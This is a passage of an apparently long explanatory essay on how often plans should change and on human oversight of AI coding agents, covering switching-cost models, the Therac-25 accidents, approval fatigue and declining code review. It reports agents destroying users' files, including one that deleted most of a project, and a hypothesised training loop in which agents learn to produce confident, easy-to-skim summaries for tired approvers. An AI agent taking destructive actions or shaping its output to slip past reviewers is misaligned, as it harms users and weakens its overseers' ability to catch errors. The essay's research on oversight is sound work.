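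The difference matters to a driver who has loaded a van in delivery order. If the plan is to visit addresses 1 to 8 in order and a customer requests a pickup at X, a planner that starts from scratch might produce the order 5, 6, 7, 8, X, 1, 2, 3, 4. Four of the original stops are out of place, so there are four missing actions and five extra ones, including X, and D is 9/17, or 0.53. Inserting X between 3 and 4 instead adds one action and leaves the other stops in order, so D is 1/17, or 0.06. If order did not count, the two new routes would appear equally stable.

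Adding X to the existing route is plan repair, which adapts the old plan instead of discarding it and replanning from scratch. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared the two approaches and found that repair kept more of the old plan and could produce a new plan more efficiently. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) lists military operations and warehouse automation among the settings where plans may need repair during execution.

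The 2006 tests covered only disruptions before anyone started carrying out the plan. In *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020) extended the comparison to plans that go wrong partway through. Their software records which earlier action makes each later one possible. When something changes, it finds the first task that can no longer go ahead and replans from the smallest part of the plan that contains it. On more than 700 problems from three standard test domains, repair generally took less computation and preserved more of the plan.

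None of this directly measures how much a change burdens people. Goldman and colleagues say that users are confused when a trivial upset causes a radical change of plan. That is plausible, but their experiments compared algorithms and didn't test users. The number of changed actions can also be a poor measure of the burden. A planner can swap two parcels still in the warehouse without anyone noticing, while moving one appointment may break a promise to a customer. Some planning researchers therefore argue that replanning should protect commitments to other people, even if that means changing more actions.

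Repairing a plan takes at least as much computation as making a new one in the worst case. When half the fleet breaks down, little of the old plan is worth keeping. A day of small repairs can also leave a route that nobody would have chosen in the morning. A delivery firm could deal with this by planning from scratch overnight, when no driver is on the road, and only repairing routes during the day.

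### How often should assignments change?

A simple model shows the trade-off between outdated plans and frequent changes. Suppose that a plan wastes none of a worker's time when it is new, and that the share it wastes grows at a steady rate a as it ages. If the planner replaces the plan every T minutes, the average loss from staleness is aT/2. Each change also costs the worker c minutes, or c/T per minute of work. The average loss is

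L = aT/2 + c/T

Lengthening the interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The loss is lowest where a/2 = c/T², which gives

T = √(2c/a)

Suppose a worker loses 2 minutes to each change and a is 0.01 per minute, so that a ten-minute-old plan wastes a tenth of the worker's time. The best interval between changes is then √400, or 20 minutes. The table shows the minutes lost per minute of work.

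| Interval | Loss from staleness | Loss from changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 10 minutes | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20 minutes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 40 minutes | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 60 minutes | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

An interval that is half or twice the ideal raises the total loss by only a quarter, so a manager doesn't need precise figures. Large errors matter much more. At five minutes, the loss is more than double the minimum because the worker spends 40% of the time changing over. Because of the square root, the best interval doubles only when the loss from each change quadruples.

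If each switch loses 0.6 seconds, as in the video recorder experiment, the best interval would be 1.4 minutes. The argument against frequent reassignment therefore holds only if switching causes losses well beyond the mental delay of picking up a task again. It is much stronger for a courier who has to turn the van around than for someone who answers short, unrelated questions at a desk.

The formula uses the same figure for the time lost to each change, however often changes occur. But more frequent changes could raise that figure if half-finished jobs pile up, if people grow tired, or if they stop preparing properly for tasks they expect to lose. Suppose that each change takes up 2 + 20/T minutes, where T is the number of minutes between changes. The time lost per change is then 3 minutes at a 20-minute interval and 6 minutes at a 5-minute interval. At the shorter interval, workers would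 be reassigned before they had settled in, so they would get nothing done. The best interval rises to about 26 minutes, and the square-root formula no longer gives it.

Each change could also do less harm as workers get used to changes, as appeared to happen in the experiment by Radović and colleagues. Using a lower figure for that harm in the formula would make shorter intervals between changes look better. But the formula has no term for a slowdown in ordinary work, which was a large part of the harm in that experiment.

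The model also assumes that every new plan changes every worker's assignment. If each plan moves only a tenth of the workers, the average time lost per worker with each new plan falls from 2 minutes to 0.2. The best interval is then 6.3 minutes and the loss is 0.06 minutes per minute, less than a third of the original minimum. An operation can therefore keep much of the benefit of fresh plans without moving most workers each time. Repair would be worth using even if the repaired plans were worse, as long as they wasted less than an additional 0.14 minutes per minute.

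### Ambulance crews, warehouse workers and drivers

Good field evidence on the human cost of algorithmic reassignment is scarce. *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks* shows how often nurses change tasks even without an algorithm reassigning them. It covers 145 shifts, with an average of 85 minutes of electronic record work in each. Nurses were interrupted by others or interrupted themselves 14 times an hour, and they switched tasks in 71% of cases. Observers counted about one error or near error per shift, and the nurses corrected two thirds of these themselves. The count does not show how many of the errors were caused by interruptions.

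When a call leaves part of a city without ambulance cover, dispatchers may move an idle crew to a nearby post, and software can recommend such moves continually. In *The effect of ambulance relocations on the performance of ambulance service providers*, van Barneveld, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016) simulated how response times depend on the number of moves. They found that a small number was enough to bring performance close to the best possible. This is evidence against constant repositioning that does not depend on any estimate of fatigue. If the later moves hardly improve response times, even a small burden on crews outweighs the benefit.

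The size of that burden is unclear. Repositioning can make a crew miss a meal break or wait in a parked vehicle instead of at a station, so it probably affects tiredness or morale. To measure the effect, a service would have to vary the number of moves at random and record sleepiness, sick leave and resignations. Such trials are hard to find for ambulance crews, couriers or warehouse pickers.

The evidence that workers depart from algorithmic instructions is better. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that packers in Alibaba's warehouses deviated from the software's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages. The researchers then changed the algorithm to anticipate when packers would want a larger box, and tested it in a randomized trial. Among targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5%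 to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%. The packers evidently had practical reasons for some deviations. However, the trial addressed instructions that were hard to follow and did not test the effect of changing instructions frequently.

Delivery drivers also depart from planned routes, partly because they know about parking, gates and customers' habits. In 2021, Amazon ran a research contest with MIT in which teams tried to predict the order of stops that experienced drivers would actually follow. Local knowledge takes time to build up, so a driver whose area changes every day has less chance to acquire it. Measuring only the time lost at each change would miss this effect.

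The best evidence on how unstable work affects effort and quitting comes from shops and restaurants, where managers change people's hours rather than their tasks. In *Call to Duty* (2021), Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou studied servers at a restaurant chain. Changes with a few days' notice had no clear effect on sales, but when managers changed a server's hours on the spot, the server's sales per check fell by about 4%. If the same holds for task assignments, the harm from a change depends heavily on how much notice people get, and a planner could reduce it by not changing assignments that start soon.

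*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomized experiment at 28 Gap clothing stores in which more stable working hours raised sales by 7% and labor productivity by 5%. The stores also received extra staff at certain times and an app for swapping shifts, which may explain some of the gains. *Uncertain Time* (Choper, Schneider and Harknett, 2022) followed hourly service workers and found that those with unpredictable schedules were more likely to leave their jobs. The schedules may not be the cause, since bad employers may have both unstable schedules and other faults. Losing an evening with one's children is also very different from being given a new picking task at the other end of an aisle, so these results cannot predict how many of a warehouse's pickers would quit.

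### Keeping assignments stable

Planners commonly limit changes by freezing part of the plan, penalizing each change, or requiring a minimum gain before they reassign anyone.

In a frozen period, the nearest part of the schedule stays fixed except in an emergency. A factory might lock the next two weeks of production, and a courier firm the next two stops on each route. People can then prepare for their next task knowing it is unlikely to change. Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu (1987), in *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons*, found in simulations that factories could freeze up to about half of the planning horizon with little increase in cost. That figure probably doesn't apply to work where urgent jobs arrive without warning. An ambulance service cannot freeze its response to emergency calls, but it could promise crews that for half an hour after they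 reach a new post, only a call will move them.

Freezing can also postpone a change without preventing it. If the workshop with the extra unit freezes its first four weeks, it keeps the batches in weeks 1 and 3 but ends week 4 one unit short. Weeks 5 and 6 then require 101 units, and the later batches move after all, from weeks 5 and 7 to weeks 5, 6 and 8. One spare unit in stock would prevent this. A little slack in stock, time or staff absorbs small disturbances that would otherwise spread through the plan.

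A change penalty makes the planner count switching costs when it compares plans. It chooses the plan with the lowest value of

operating cost + p × number of changed assignments

where p is the cost of one change. Suppose that a new set of routes would save 12 minutes of driving but change the assignments of nine drivers, while a repaired version would save 8 minutes and change two. At 2 minutes per change, the first plan loses 6 minutes overall and the second gains 4. With no penalty, the planner would choose the first. The penalty can vary by person and moment, so that it costs more to redirect a driver who has nearly arrived than one who has not yet left. It can also be lower at natural breaks, when a worker has just finished a job and has no place to lose.

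Requiring a minimum gain before each change is simpler, and it protects workers from changes caused by noise in the estimates. Suppose that two jobs are equally good for a courier, but the software re-estimates the time for each job every minute, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If it always picks the job with the shorter estimate, it will change the assignment about 30 times an hour. If each change takes 2 minutes, the courier would spend the entire hour changing direction. If the software reassigns the courier only when the estimated saving is at least 5 minutes, the number of changes falls to about two an hour.

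The threshold should be higher than the loss from a change when estimates are noisy, because the job that looks best is often the one whose time the software has underestimated. But every increase also rules out some real improvements. With a threshold of 5 minutes and the same errors, each new estimate has only about one chance in three of triggering a change that would actually save 4 minutes. Such a change is worth making if switching loses 2 minutes, and a fleet of 100 couriers could miss or delay many of them in a day. To set the threshold well, a firm needs to know how much its own workers lose from a change. Vehicle records can show the lost driving time, but someone has to go out and look for other losses, such as a parcel left at the wrong door after a rushed change of route.

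## The view that speed makes people approve without checking

The worry is that when requests arrive faster than people can examine them, people keep approving them, and their approval no longer protects anyone. Approving an AI agent's command takes one keystroke, and unlike a courier, who soon notices a pointless detour, the person who approves the command may never learn whether it was a good idea.

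Approving without checking can come from the same calculation as alert fatigue, in which people comply too little with warnings, although the two habits look like opposites. A doctor who dismisses every drug warning and a programmer who approves every command are both pressing the button that lets them get on with their work.

### When a check is worth the effort

Suppose that a share p of an agent's requests are dangerous. A check takes time c and catches a dangerous request with probability d, and each catch saves a loss of H. Checking is worthwhile if

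p × d × H > c

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the damage takes two hours to repair, a 30-second check that catches 80% of dangerous commands saves about 6 seconds of repair time on average (0.001 × 0.8 × 7,200). A programmer who skips the check therefore saves about 24 seconds per command on average. If a dangerous command could destroy a month's work, or about 160 hours, the check saves nearly 8 minutes on average, and skipping it would be reckless.

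The formula also applies to alerts, with p as the share that are true and H as the harm from ignoring a true one. When a check isn't worth the effort, people tend to give whichever answer is easier. A drug warning interrupts a prescription the doctor has already chosen, so dismissing the warning is easier than choosing another drug. A permission prompt delays work the programmer has asked for, so approving is easier than refusing and explaining what to do instead. Most warnings are unimportant and most commands are harmless, so the easier answer is usually right, which makes the habit hard to break.

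A designer can turn unchecked approvals into unchecked refusals by changing which answer is easier. If an agent's requests were refused automatically after a minute without an answer, a busy programmer would let few dangerous commands through unread but would block a lot of useful work.

Speed can affect every part of the calculation except the loss. When other requests are waiting, a check delays them too, so it uses more than 30 seconds in total. People find less when they hurry, which lowers d. An agent that asks about smaller steps lowers p. Suppose a job contains one dangerous step. If the agent asks for approval 100 times, p is 1% and a check saves 58 seconds on average, nearly twice the time it takes. If the agent asks 1,000 times, the average saving falls to 6 seconds, and it makes sense to stop reading the requests unless the smaller steps are much quicker to check.

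In practice nobody knows p, and people who don't check learn about it slowly. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and someone approves 500 in a row without reading them, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 was dangerous. The approver also saves time while the loss may fall on an employer or a customer, so approving without checking can make sense for the approver even when it is bad for others.

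If this explanation is right, people will check selectively, and having free time won't by itself make them check a request that doesn't seem worth checking. Claude Code users reject far more plans than commands, which fits this pattern because a single plan can determine hours of work.

### Less time to look

Automation bias is the unquestioning acceptance of a machine's advice, and an experimenter can detect it only when the advice is wrong. Bono planted errors in the advice given in the phishing trial, but all the participants had the same incentive to hurry, so the trial does not show how much time pressure adds to the bias.

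In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had participants screen X-ray images of luggage, with 4.5 seconds for some images and 9 seconds for others. Some participants worked alone, some had a highly reliable automated aid, and others had a less reliable one. In one experiment, the aid's advice appeared before participants inspected the image, and they did worse with less time whether or not they had an aid. In another, the advice appeared after they inspected the image, and only the people who worked alone did worse with less time.

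These results don't support the simplest version of the view, that hurried people just accept the advice. If they did, a person and an aid together would do exactly as well as the aid alone, however short the time. Mostly they did worse, so participants must have overruled good advice more often than they corrected bad advice. Time pressure made their judgment worse, but they still used it. However, they had no other work waiting, so they had less reason to skip a check than an operator with a queue.

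### Pressing "P" to proceed

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses, some of them fatal. They reconstructed what went wrong from sources that included an operator's testimony and the manufacturer's explanations.

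The machine stopped often. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the investigation, describes two kinds of stop. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", which supposedly meant a less serious problem, the operator could press the "P" key to proceed with the same settings. The software allowed this five times before it forced a reset. Some error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation.

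One operator testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Looking into each one for ten minutes would have taken nearly seven hours and stopped treatment.

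The cancer center in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years without a serious accident. On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, quickly corrected the mistake and started the beam. The machine paused and displayed the message "Malfunction 54". It also showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units of radiation she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she normally did after a pause.

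The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to go for help when the operator pressed the key. He then felt a shock in his arm. She could not see or hear him, because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the 180 the doctors had prescribed.

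The accident shows how a dangerous habit forms. Frequent harmless stops made a serious fault seem unlikely, and the operator could continue by pressing one key. But it is weaker evidence that the habit killed patients. Three weeks later, the same fault occurred while the same operator was treating another man. This time the intercom worked, and she ran into the room when she heard him moaning, but he still died within three weeks. The first burst of radiation could be fatal by itself, before the machine paused and the operator could choose to continue.

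A conscientious operator would also have found little by checking, so d in the calculation was close to zero. An AECL technician later testified that "Malfunction 54" meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display suggested that it was too low. In an earlier accident in Hamilton, Ontario, the screen showed that the patient had received no dose, and the operator pressed "P" four times, according to *Accident Accounts*, a case history on ComputingCases.org. Even AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault when they spent a day testing the Tyler machine after the first accident there.

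Speed contributed in other ways. The hospital's physicist found that the overdose happened only when an operator edited the prescription quickly, as practiced operators do. The software could miss a change made while it was setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. AECL had also made data entry faster before it delivered the first machine. Operators originally had to retype treatment data at the console, where the software compared the values with the settings in the treatment room. After they complained that this was slow, AECL let them copy the data by pressing the return key, which meant the comparison always found a match.

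The Therac-20, an older model, had the same software fault, but it also had independent circuits that kept the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner report that at the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, the fault only blew fuses and tripped breakers. The Therac-20 was safer even though its users were no more attentive, because safety did not depend on their approval alone.

### Agents that ask before they act

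AI programming agents also ask for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing access to people's files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. The title refers to "YOLO mode" (from "you only live once"), a nickname for settings that approve every action automatically. Harm had occurred in 158 of the reports. The others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited.

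Failed human review was a contributing cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide, and six involved both problems. The AI model was a contributing cause in 168 reports, and the software that runs its commands was one in 218, so failed review was usually one of several causes.

The 80 cases make up 28% of the reports. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. If users of other agents behave similarly, automatic approval is barely more common among the reports than in ordinary use, so the 28% is not strong evidence against it. The comparison is rough, because people choose which incidents to publicize and may not mention their settings. Still, a count of failures cannot show how much safer the same people would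 have been with prompts.

A prompt usually shows the command that the agent wants to run, not the files it will change. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so someone can read the request carefully and still not know what they are approving. As with "Malfunction 54", more time might not help much unless the screen showed more useful information.

The reports also show how much H can vary. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the damage, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss. One user turned off a protection against deleting files so that an agent could clean up duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Habitually approving commands without checking makes sense when they are easy to undo, but it can be disastrous for the few that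 are not, especially when both kinds appear in identical approval boxes.

### Familiar prompts and deadlines

People who use these agents describe the effort of checking and the pressure to move on. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports a survey of 107 practitioners on permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another said that with a deadline three hours away, they would read nothing, test whether the result worked and ship it.

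Of these practitioners, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write files, delete them or gain more privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. The calculation predicts this pattern. The survey is less useful for isolating the effect of time pressure, because the 42.1% who said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning chose an answer that listed time, fatigue and information overload together as reasons.

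Self-reports may also overstate how carefully people check. In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, the testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands and did no worse in longer sessions.

The testers' decline looks like habit or fatigue, though those who had handled 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click from the start, rather than becoming careless over long sessions. Anthropic also did not vary how much time testers had, so the test cannot show whether hurry contributed.

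### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People who stop approving each action individually may still supervise the system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

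Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This would be a sensible response to the calculation, because watching for trouble takes less effort than answering every prompt and saves attention for when it is needed. It would also contradict the idea that people who stop approving each step have stopped paying attention.

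The figures don't rule out the more worrying view that people approve actions without checking them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users do not intervene much more often than less experienced ones, and the difference is only four turns in every 100. Some of that difference may also come from objections that users would otherwise have made by refusing a prompt. A user who approves each step can redirect the agent by refusing, but with automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to stop it. Total intervention could therefore fall even as interruptions rise.

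Anthropic used its own model to classify people's reasons for interrupting agents in 500,000 cases. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, the user had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step personally (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). Most of these interruptions were to steer the agent's work. Someone who notices that an agent has misunderstood a task may still miss a command that leaks a password, because the command runs in an instant and does not spoil the result.

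The averages also don't show that the people who interrupted were the same people who had approved everything. Users who stay for 750 sessions probably differ from those who leave after ten, and part of the shift may be people changing a default setting they never liked. Anthropic could test its interpretation by comparing each user's interruptions before and after they turn on automatic approval, and by checking how often the interruptions come in time to prevent damage.

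People tend to be least involved in the work that is hardest to understand, because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on the most complex.

### Whether supervising wears out the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent gradually destroys the abilities that supervision requires, so the problem is more than a user getting tired late in a long session. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice people get and the less they know about the current situation, so they are least prepared when their help is most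 needed.

In their account, the user of an agent has to pursue a goal, judge each step toward it and foresee harmful side effects while the agent produces plans and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. People respond by relying on shortcuts, such as taking a fluent explanation as a sign that the work is sound or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Over time, they lose practice at the task and become worse at recognizing mistakes.

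Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approval could shape future agents. If a company trains a model on what users approve, and tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the model may learn to produce more of them. Users would then have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility that nobody has observed.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, as people learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize in the middle of a plan. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but warn that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. They also answer those who expect well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, saying that nobody has yet shown this to be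 possible and that training on the preferences of inattentive users would not achieve it.

The evidence for the strongest part of this argument is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of skill loss in other kinds of work, reports from developers, and early research that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of these sources follows the same people over months of supervising agents to measure whether they get worse at catching errors. Anthropic's experienced users interrupt more often than beginners, which is weak evidence against such a decline.

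People may check poorly because they are tired, because they have lost their skills, or because they have decided that checking isn't worth the effort. These explanations are easy to confuse because they produce the same approvals. Tired people should improve after a break, and people who have decided not to bother should improve as soon as the stakes rise. People who have lost their skills should still miss errors when they are rested and trying hard. An employer could tell these explanations apart by planting errors before and after a break, and by sometimes offering a reward for finding them.

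Mitchell and colleagues also propose planted errors as a remedy, along with breaks, rotation between tasks, and asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's. The last proposal fits the luggage experiment, in which people coped better with time pressure when they inspected the image first. Planted errors can make checking worth the reviewer's time. Suppose a firm plants an error in one of every 100 requests and sends anyone who misses it for an hour's retraining. If a 30-second check catches 80% of planted errors, it saves the reviewer an average of 29 seconds of retraining per request (0.01 × 0.8 × 3,600). Adding the 6 seconds from the earlier example brings the total to 35 seconds, which is more than the check takes.

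### Twice the output and no more reversals

If careless approval were as harmful as this view suggests, a company that greatly increased its output without enough reviewers would soon have trouble. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study covers 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers reached the target after ten months, while review became thinner.

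| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes before the target, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. People reviewed more changes but fell behind, and much of their extra reviewing consisted of approvals without comment. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but He and colleagues found that the median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly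 doubled while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month.

The share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. In the weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author did not open bug fixes more often than new features. AI-written changes also drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, so reviewers were not simply approving them without checking.

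This is evidence against the claim that reducing human review quickly lets many bad changes through. It is much weaker evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because most kinds of damage never lead to a reversal. A change is reversed only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is easier than fixing the fault. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Code that works but is hard to understand slows down everyone who edits it later, but nobody reverses it for that reason. He and colleagues note that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain.

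By the researchers' estimate, reversals per developer rose 1.4 times while all changes rose 1.8 times, so each developer had more reversals to deal with even though reversals made up a smaller share of changes. Automated review expanded at the same time and may have caught errors that people would otherwise have found, in which case the company replaced one check with another rather than losing it. Developers also chose when and how heavily to use AI, and may have given it the safer changes.

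Mistaken approvals are also easier to catch or undo in software development. Developers can test a change before release and usually restore the old version afterwards, whereas many of the users in the file-damage reports could not get their files back. A steady reversal rate in a code repository is therefore weak evidence that people can safely approve actions with little checking when they supervise a radiation machine, or even an agent with access to someone's only copy of their photographs.

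Scrutiny has also declined in code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organizations. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. For changes with no trace of AI, the figure was 46%. Reviewers were commenting less on both kinds of change, perhaps because they had more to review or because automated reviewers now made the routine comments. A company could test these explanations by giving a random sample of accepted changes to rested reviewers with plenty of time and counting the serious faults they find.

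## Whether speed raises or lowers operators' trust

People who approve an agent's commands unread may trust the agent, or they may just want to get on with their work. Researchers disagree about how speed affects trust itself. Some expect operators to see quick answers as a sign of competence. Others expect speed to undermine trust, because a planner that replaces its schedule every 30 seconds can look indecisive, and operators never find out whether the last schedule would have worked.

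These claims concern different kinds of speed. Response time is how long a system takes to answer a request, and revision frequency is how often it changes an answer it has already given. For example, a route planner may answer instantly and then keep changing the route all day. Researchers have mostly studied response time.

### Slow algorithms and slow colleagues

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. In several, participants imagined having a job, such as sales officer, in which they received forecasts from either a colleague or an algorithm. Each forecast came with a note on how long it had taken, such as "immediately" or "after a long pause", and participants rated how accurate they thought the forecast was.

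In the study that looked most closely at the reasons, 486 participants gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Source of the forecast | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

The loss for a slow algorithm was only about a seventh of the gain for a slow colleague. Participants thought slow forecasts had taken more effort in both cases. But 81% considered forecasting difficult for a person and 79% considered it easy for an algorithm, so the extra effort counted only in the colleague's favor.

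The penalty for slow predictions grew with experience. When 236 people rated an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, those who saw only slow predictions rated the first one 0.44 points lower than those who saw only quick ones. By the last match, the gap was 0.78 points. This matters for supervisors, who may use the same system every day for years.

Participants still preferred quick predictions when money was at stake. In the last study, 200 participants each picked three predictions and earned five pence for every one that came true. Quick predictions had supposedly taken 1 to 3 seconds and slow ones 11 to 13. The researchers assigned these times at random, so the times were unrelated to quality, yet 63.5% of the picks were quick predictions. The share was 67.6% among Americans, who knew less about the English league, and 59.3% among British participants.

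It is less clear that speed increased trust. In another study, participants were more willing to ignore an algorithm and ask a colleague when the algorithm was slow. A separate group of 50 people who knew nothing about the timing answered almost exactly like those with a quick algorithm. Participants seem to have expected a quick answer and trusted the algorithm less when it was slow. However, they read about the delays rather than experiencing them, and had no other work to do.

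### Waiting for an answer from an AI system

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) had people do simple visual recognition tasks with advice from an algorithm that answered quickly or slowly. People were better at telling good advice from bad when the algorithm was slow, which is different from trusting it more overall. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, reports that with slower responses, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, people said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own estimate with the algorithm's.

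Both sets of results can be true, because a delay may make people think slightly less of an algorithm in general while giving them time to judge each piece of advice better. Park and colleagues suggest slowing algorithms down for important decisions, such as whether to grant parole. The same delay would be less useful to a supervisor with other tasks waiting, since most people would spend it on the next task.

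Recent experiments with AI chatbots give mixed results. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot for writing or advice. Its answers began to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, then continued at the same pace for everyone. On a seven-point scale, people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful (5.76) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). The 2-second group also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did. But neither trust ratings nor the number of prompts people sent differed significantly between the groups.

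Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 14% suspected a technical fault. The same pause can therefore raise one user's opinion of a system and lower another's. In conversations with animated virtual agents, the negative effect seems to be stronger. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that longer delays lowered people's ratings of the agent's competence and their willingness to talk to it again.

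The largest study, *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), used visitors to compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. To save money, the site randomly replayed some stored answers instead of generating new ones. A typical replay filled the screen in 0.3 seconds, while a typical new answer appeared gradually over 4.3 seconds. The study found that a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. When identical texts were compared, the same answer won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often.

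Other data from the same site contradict the idea that people trust slower AI more. When heavy traffic slowed answers that were already appearing gradually on screen, visitors were not detectably more likely to vote for the slower ones. Each doubling of the wait also made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question. People apparently valued seeing the answer appear gradually, or found it easier to read that way, but did not value the extra time.

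### Why the results differ

Perceived difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Two smaller studies by Efendić and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task by giving the forecaster either nine or ten useful facts or only one or two. When the task was hard, participants rated slow forecasts as more accurate than quick ones. People may think that a computer only has to calculate to make a forecast, but that advice on a career change takes thought. This would fit the results of Tan and colleagues.

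Difficulty doesn't explain everything, though, because many of the repeated questions on compar:IA were as easy as naming the capital of France, and instant answers lost votes even when both answers were short. The way an answer appears seems to matter separately from how long it takes. The studies also measured different things: expected accuracy, thoughtfulness, willingness to follow advice, and preference between two texts. A person could prefer text that appears gradually without trusting its source any more.

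A few seconds of response time matter little to most supervisors. Operators in the MIT simulator do not sit waiting for the planner. Their trust depends more on what happens after they accept a schedule, which takes time to see.

### Trust that lags behind performance

In Clare's model of the MIT simulator, an operator's trust follows the planner's perceived capability after a delay. The simulated operator judges that capability by comparing how well the mission seems to be going with how well they expect it to go. The larger the shortfall, the less capable the planner seems, so an operator who expects little can trust a poor planner. With the values Clare used for the 20-minute missions, perceived capability drops to 50% when performance is 13% below expectations.

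Trust then moves toward perceived capability at a rate that depends on the gap between them:

change in trust per second = (C − T) / τ

Here T is trust, C is perceived capability, and τ is the time constant, in seconds. If capability suddenly changes to a new level and stays there, trust after t seconds is

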